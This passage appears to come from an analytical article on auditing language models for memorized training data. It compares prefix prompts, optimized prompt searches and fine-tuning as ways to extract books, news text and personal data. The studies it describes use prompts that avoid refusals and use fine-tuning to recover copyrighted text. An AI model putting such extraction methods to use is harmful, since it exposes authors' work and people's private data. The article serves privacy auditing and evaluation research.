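These are 5 of the 15 combinations of domain and length. Across all 15, the optimized outputs scored higher than the prefix outputs in 8, which is not a clear advantage. The optimized outputs also scored higher than the real training text in 7. An imperfect copy cannot be more of a training text than the original, so in those 7 the score must have reflected something other than whether the text was in the training data.

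The likely cause is that many membership tests rely on the probability a model assigns to a text. Models tend to generate text to which they assign a high probability, whether or not they memorized it. A high score for a generated text is therefore weak evidence that it came from the training data.

### Separating memorized text from likely text

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a way to discount common text. In the paper's example, a model may give "John Doe" a high probability after "The murder was committed by" because the name is a common placeholder, even if the model has not memorized any particular document.

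Their metric compares the suffix's probability after its own prefix, P(s|p), with its average probability after other prefixes, P(s). A passage counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

- P(s|p) > m, so the model is reasonably likely to produce the suffix.
- P(s|p) / P(s) > n, so the suffix is much more likely after this prefix than in general.

Suppose a suffix has a probability of 0.5 after its own prefix. If its average probability after other prefixes is 0.2, the ratio is only 2.5, and the suffix is probably just common. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000, which suggests a specific link between prefix and suffix.

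To estimate P(s) without retraining, Tiwari and colleagues give the model 5,000 random prefixes from the training data and average the probability of the suffix over them. They checked the metric against a more direct but compute-intensive method, in which they retrained a model without a given passage and recorded how much less probable the passage became. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 on 50 passages with a small GPT-2 model.

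On the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The highest share was for four-token names of people, places and organizations. In a separate set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, around 40% still failed. These shares depend on the threshold n. Tiwari and colleagues set n from examples of easily predicted text, and it does not guarantee a fixed false-positive rate.

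Tiwari and colleagues' metric would need changes before it could show how much of the overlap in Alpaca against Vicuna was memorized. It measures the probability of the exact suffix, but most of the optimized prompts produced only loose matches. Tiwari and colleagues have not yet adapted it to instruction-tuned models, and they did not study prompt searches. A prompt that reveals the suffix would raise P(s|p) without changing P(s), so the ratio would be high even for text the model had never seen. The metric can help account for common text, but detecting prompts that leak the suffix requires running the same search on unseen passages.

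## What the result means for privacy audits and leakage tests

Kassem and colleagues also tried their search on tasks that resemble real audits, such as checking whether a model has forgotten a book, recovering copyrighted text from a commercial model and looking for personal data. The optimized prompts at least roughly doubled the baseline's score on each of these three tasks. A leakage test that uses only prefixes can therefore miss a lot, but it is less clear how much of the recovered text the models had memorized.

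### Unlearning, copyright and personal data

Unlearning means removing particular texts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich used it to try to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2. Kassem and colleagues tested the resulting model on 300 passages of 300 tokens each. Overlap with the books was 10.2% with prefixes and 23.6% with optimized prompts, a relative gain of 131%. They report the gain as 56.6%, which is roughly the difference divided by the higher score instead of the lower one.

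The test shows that a low prefix score is not enough to certify unlearning, but it does not establish that the books survived in the model. In the BookMIA control, books outside the training data scored 16.7, so much of the unlearned model's 23.6 could arise without memory of Harry Potter. The prefix score is below the floor of about 18% for unrelated books, perhaps because the unlearned model gave short or irrelevant answers to prefixes. A stronger test would run the same search on the original Llama 2, the unlearned version and a comparable model that had never seen the books. If the unlearning worked, the last two should score about the same.

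For the copyright test, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts for 200 BookMIA excerpts and 100 New York Times articles. Average overlap was about 25%, twice what they got by asking for the text or asking the model to continue it. On the Harry Potter passages, GPT-4 refused 13.65% of prefix prompts and GPT-4o refused 26.19%, while the optimized prompts got responses for all 300 passages.

The personal-data test appears only in the preprint. Kassem and colleagues used pattern matching to search 9,000 passages of web text and code for phone numbers, email and street addresses, zip codes, credit card and social security numbers, bitcoin addresses and URLs. They then looked for the same items in the models' outputs. The optimized prompts recovered 10.28% of the items on average, compared with 4.23% for the prefixes.

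These figures are hard to interpret as leaks of private information because many URLs are not personal. For example, the standard Apache License header contains a URL, so a model that reproduces the header counts as recovering an item. Kassem and colleagues do not give separate results for each type of item.

GPT-4 also wrote the initial prompts from the full passages, so an item could pass from the passage into the prompt and then into the answer. One initial prompt printed in the preprint contains the licence's web address, although the optimized version omits it. The overlap penalty does little to prevent this for an item as short as a phone number. A sound version of this test would exclude every item that appears in the prompt.

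### What different testers can conclude

Kassem and colleagues describe their approach as "mainly an auditing method" that requires access to some of the training data. A developer has this access, and so does an outside auditor if the developer shares the data.

If a passage scores high and similar unseen text scores much lower, the model has probably memorized part of the passage, and at least one prompt can make the model output it. The score does not measure how likely a user is to write such a prompt, because the search for prompts started from the passage itself.

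A low score shows only that this search failed. Suppose an auditor is looking for an exact phone number, and each attempt has the same independent probability q of producing it. The chance of 72 failures in a row is (1 − q)^72, which is still 5% when q is about 4%. The auditor therefore cannot rule out a number that appears in one answer out of 25. With access to the model's token probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of an exact suffix and detect much rarer leaks for a given prompt.

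Authors and newspapers have their own text but usually do not know whether a model was trained on it. They can run the search through an ordinary chat service. A moderately high score would not prove that the developer used their work, since books outside the training data also produce overlap, and a low score would not show that the developer left the work out. A long exact copy would be much better evidence that the work was used, especially if the prompt contained none of it.

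An outsider who lacks the text cannot calculate the score, and no one has tested the classifier that might replace it in a working attack. Even if a prompt produced a real person's address, the outsider would need another source to tell it apart from an invented one. The 23.7% gain therefore measures what a well-informed auditor can find and does not estimate an outsider's success rate.

### Ordinary prompts recover much less

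In a June 2026 study, Barmina and colleagues measured how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested three base models with public training data: Comma and DFM Decoder, with 7 billion parameters each, and OLMo 3, with 32 billion. Some prompts were everyday sentences, and others came from unseen documents that resembled the model's training data. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training collection, then generated 10 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts in each setting.

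The table shows how often the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the training collection. The ranges cover four pairings of model and collection.

| Prompt | Share of outputs with a match | Share of prompts with a match in 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| 50-token prefix from the training data | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

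Ordinary sentences produced far fewer long copies than prefixes did. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because an optimized prompt, unlike an ordinary sentence, describes one passage in detail and was chosen over dozens of alternatives. Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts that mention a document's topic, title or author, which they consider intermediate between ordinary sentences and prefixes. Kassem and colleagues' prompts belong in this untested group. Barmina and colleagues also warn against applying their results to instruction-tuned models without further tests.

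Barmina and colleagues also count text copied from any training document, not just the one that supplied the prompt. When the prompt was a prefix from a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long copies came from other documents, so a test that looked for one specific passage would have missed them.

### Fine-tuning can restore hidden text

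In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) looked for passages copied exactly from 81 copyrighted books. Niloofar Mireshghallah also co-wrote *Alpaca against Vicuna*. The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, gave the model a plot summary of each excerpt and generated 100 outputs per summary. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's words that appeared in exact matches of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the summary.

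The released GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36%, and none of its exact copies was longer than 26 words. The earlier average ROUGE-L of about 25% could also reflect many short fragments and no long copy. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different texts, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

After further fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced much more text, even from books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data. The change is clearest in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released both the base and the tuned weights. Instruction tuning hid most of the text in that model without removing it. Coverage was 92.0% for the base model, fell to 10.5–24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose again to 49.7–80.3% after fine-tuning on another author's novels.

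Plot summaries can leak information about the text, as Cooper has argued. As a check, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on machine-written stories instead of real novels and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. These models produced almost no long copies, while models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels produced about as many as those fine-tuned on a contemporary author's work. The information in the summaries therefore cannot explain the long copies on its own.

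*Retracing the Past*, from November 2025, also reports extraction from tuned models after further fine-tuning. Of 500 outputs from each model, 6.0% from Llama 3 70B Instruct and 2.8% from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contained an exact 50-token match with public training datasets. When the researchers allowed up to 10 of the 50 tokens to differ, the rates rose to 18.8% and 10.6%. They needed the model's weights to build their prompts, but no training text. On Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model, the rate of exact matches was 3.0% with fine-tuning and 1.2% without it.

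Both studies support Kassem and colleagues' main warning that a tuned model can score low on a leakage test and still have memorized text. They do not show that better-worded prompts alone would recover that text. Changing a model's weights requires a different kind of access from sending it prompts, so an audit should report results from the two separately.

### Most strongly memorized text survives a change of context

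In their October 2026 study, Satvaty and colleagues also counted the passages a model could complete only with another document in front of the prefix, and those it could complete only without one. They counted a passage as exposed if the model gave the exact next 32 tokens a probability above e^−16, or about 1 in 9 million. This threshold is lenient, since at exactly that probability an attacker would need about 6 million attempts for an even chance of getting those tokens.

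Given 32-token prefixes, Llama-3-8B-Instruct exposed 116 of roughly 49,400 passages without context and 95 with a related document in front. Based on the overlap that Satvaty and colleagues report, 88 passages were exposed both times, 28 only without the document and 7 only with it. With 128-token prefixes, 635 were exposed both times, 24 only without the document and 37 only with it.

A small minority of passages appeared only with context, and most changes involved passages close to the threshold. If optimized prompts behave similarly, they would mainly add weakly memorized passages to those that a long prefix already finds. But Satvaty and colleagues did not search for the best context, and they left out the chat template, which could still hide many strongly memorized passages.

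### What a sound audit would report

No single kind of prompt found all the memorized text in these studies, so an audit needs several. For a chat model, these should include prefixes with and without the chat template, questions that describe a passage, ordinary requests, and generation without a prompt. If customers can fine-tune the model, auditors should repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

Privacy audits and leakage tests should give each kind of prompt the same number of attempts, which the 2024 comparison did not do. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, making ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate of prefixes from 9–14% to 21–36% with no change to the prompts.

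Every test also needs non-members that match the members in type, style and age. The auditor should run both the prefix test and the prompt search on them. The part of the search's gain that depends on training is then:

(members with search − members with prefix) − (non-members with search − non-members with prefix)

Suppose the search raises the score from 18 to 23 for training books and from 14 to 16 for unseen books. Training books gain 5 points and unseen books gain 2, so only the 3-point difference is evidence of additional memorized text. This calculation requires prefix scores, which the BookMIA control lacks.

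An audit report should give the length of exact copies alongside ROUGE-L, because even a measure based on exact matches can mislead if it accepts short ones. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, matches covered an average of 48.5% of the text. More than three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, which is less than 3% of the text on average. Individual cases can be far above that average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in copies of more than 50 words.

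A phone number has to match exactly, but when the content matters more than the wording, exact matching can miss memorization. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the examples that developers use to tune models. They found that OLMo 2 13B had reproduced a maths problem with the same question, working and answer but different wrong options. A character-based measure scored the similarity at 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while a measure based on meaning scored it at 0.99. They estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of memorization at least tenfold. But a measure based on meaning would also give a model credit for restating a detailed question, so comparison with non-members becomes even more important.

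Finally, the audit should report worst-case leakage and leakage in ordinary use as separate results. Barmina and colleagues propose a ratio for comparing them:

leakage without an attack / (leakage without an attack + leakage under attack)

A ratio below 0.5 means that the attack extracts more copied text than prompting without it. OLMo 3 produced a long copy in 41.4% of outputs without a prompt and in about 9% with a prefix, so its ratio was 0.82. With ordinary sentences as prompts, all the ratios for long copies were between 0.035 and 0.220. The ratio is meaningful only alongside the two rates, because a model that leaks 1% of the time without the attack and 9% with it has the same ratio as one that leaks 0.01% and 0.09% of the time. Barmina and colleagues present the ratio as a research measure and say that it is not suitable for legal compliance.

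### The European test for anonymity

In December 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) answered the question of what a developer must show before calling a model anonymous. The EDPB's job is to keep the application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consistent across countries. The question matters because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if this involves no personal data.

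The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for a model trained on personal data. The likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, "intentionally or not". Both likelihoods are judged against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case from the developer's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. The EDPB does not prescribe a particular extraction test or set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

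Under this standard, a low prefix score on a chat model would be weak evidence of anonymity, because other prompts are an obvious means of extracting data. A high ROUGE-L score would also be inconclusive, since the overlapping text may contain no information about a person. The tests need to look specifically for personal data, under both deliberate attacks and ordinary use.

Whether these tests must also cover fine-tuning probably depends on how the developer releases the model. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary of the opinion, lists the context of release among the factors for authorities to consider. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Users can also fine-tune some closed models, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services.
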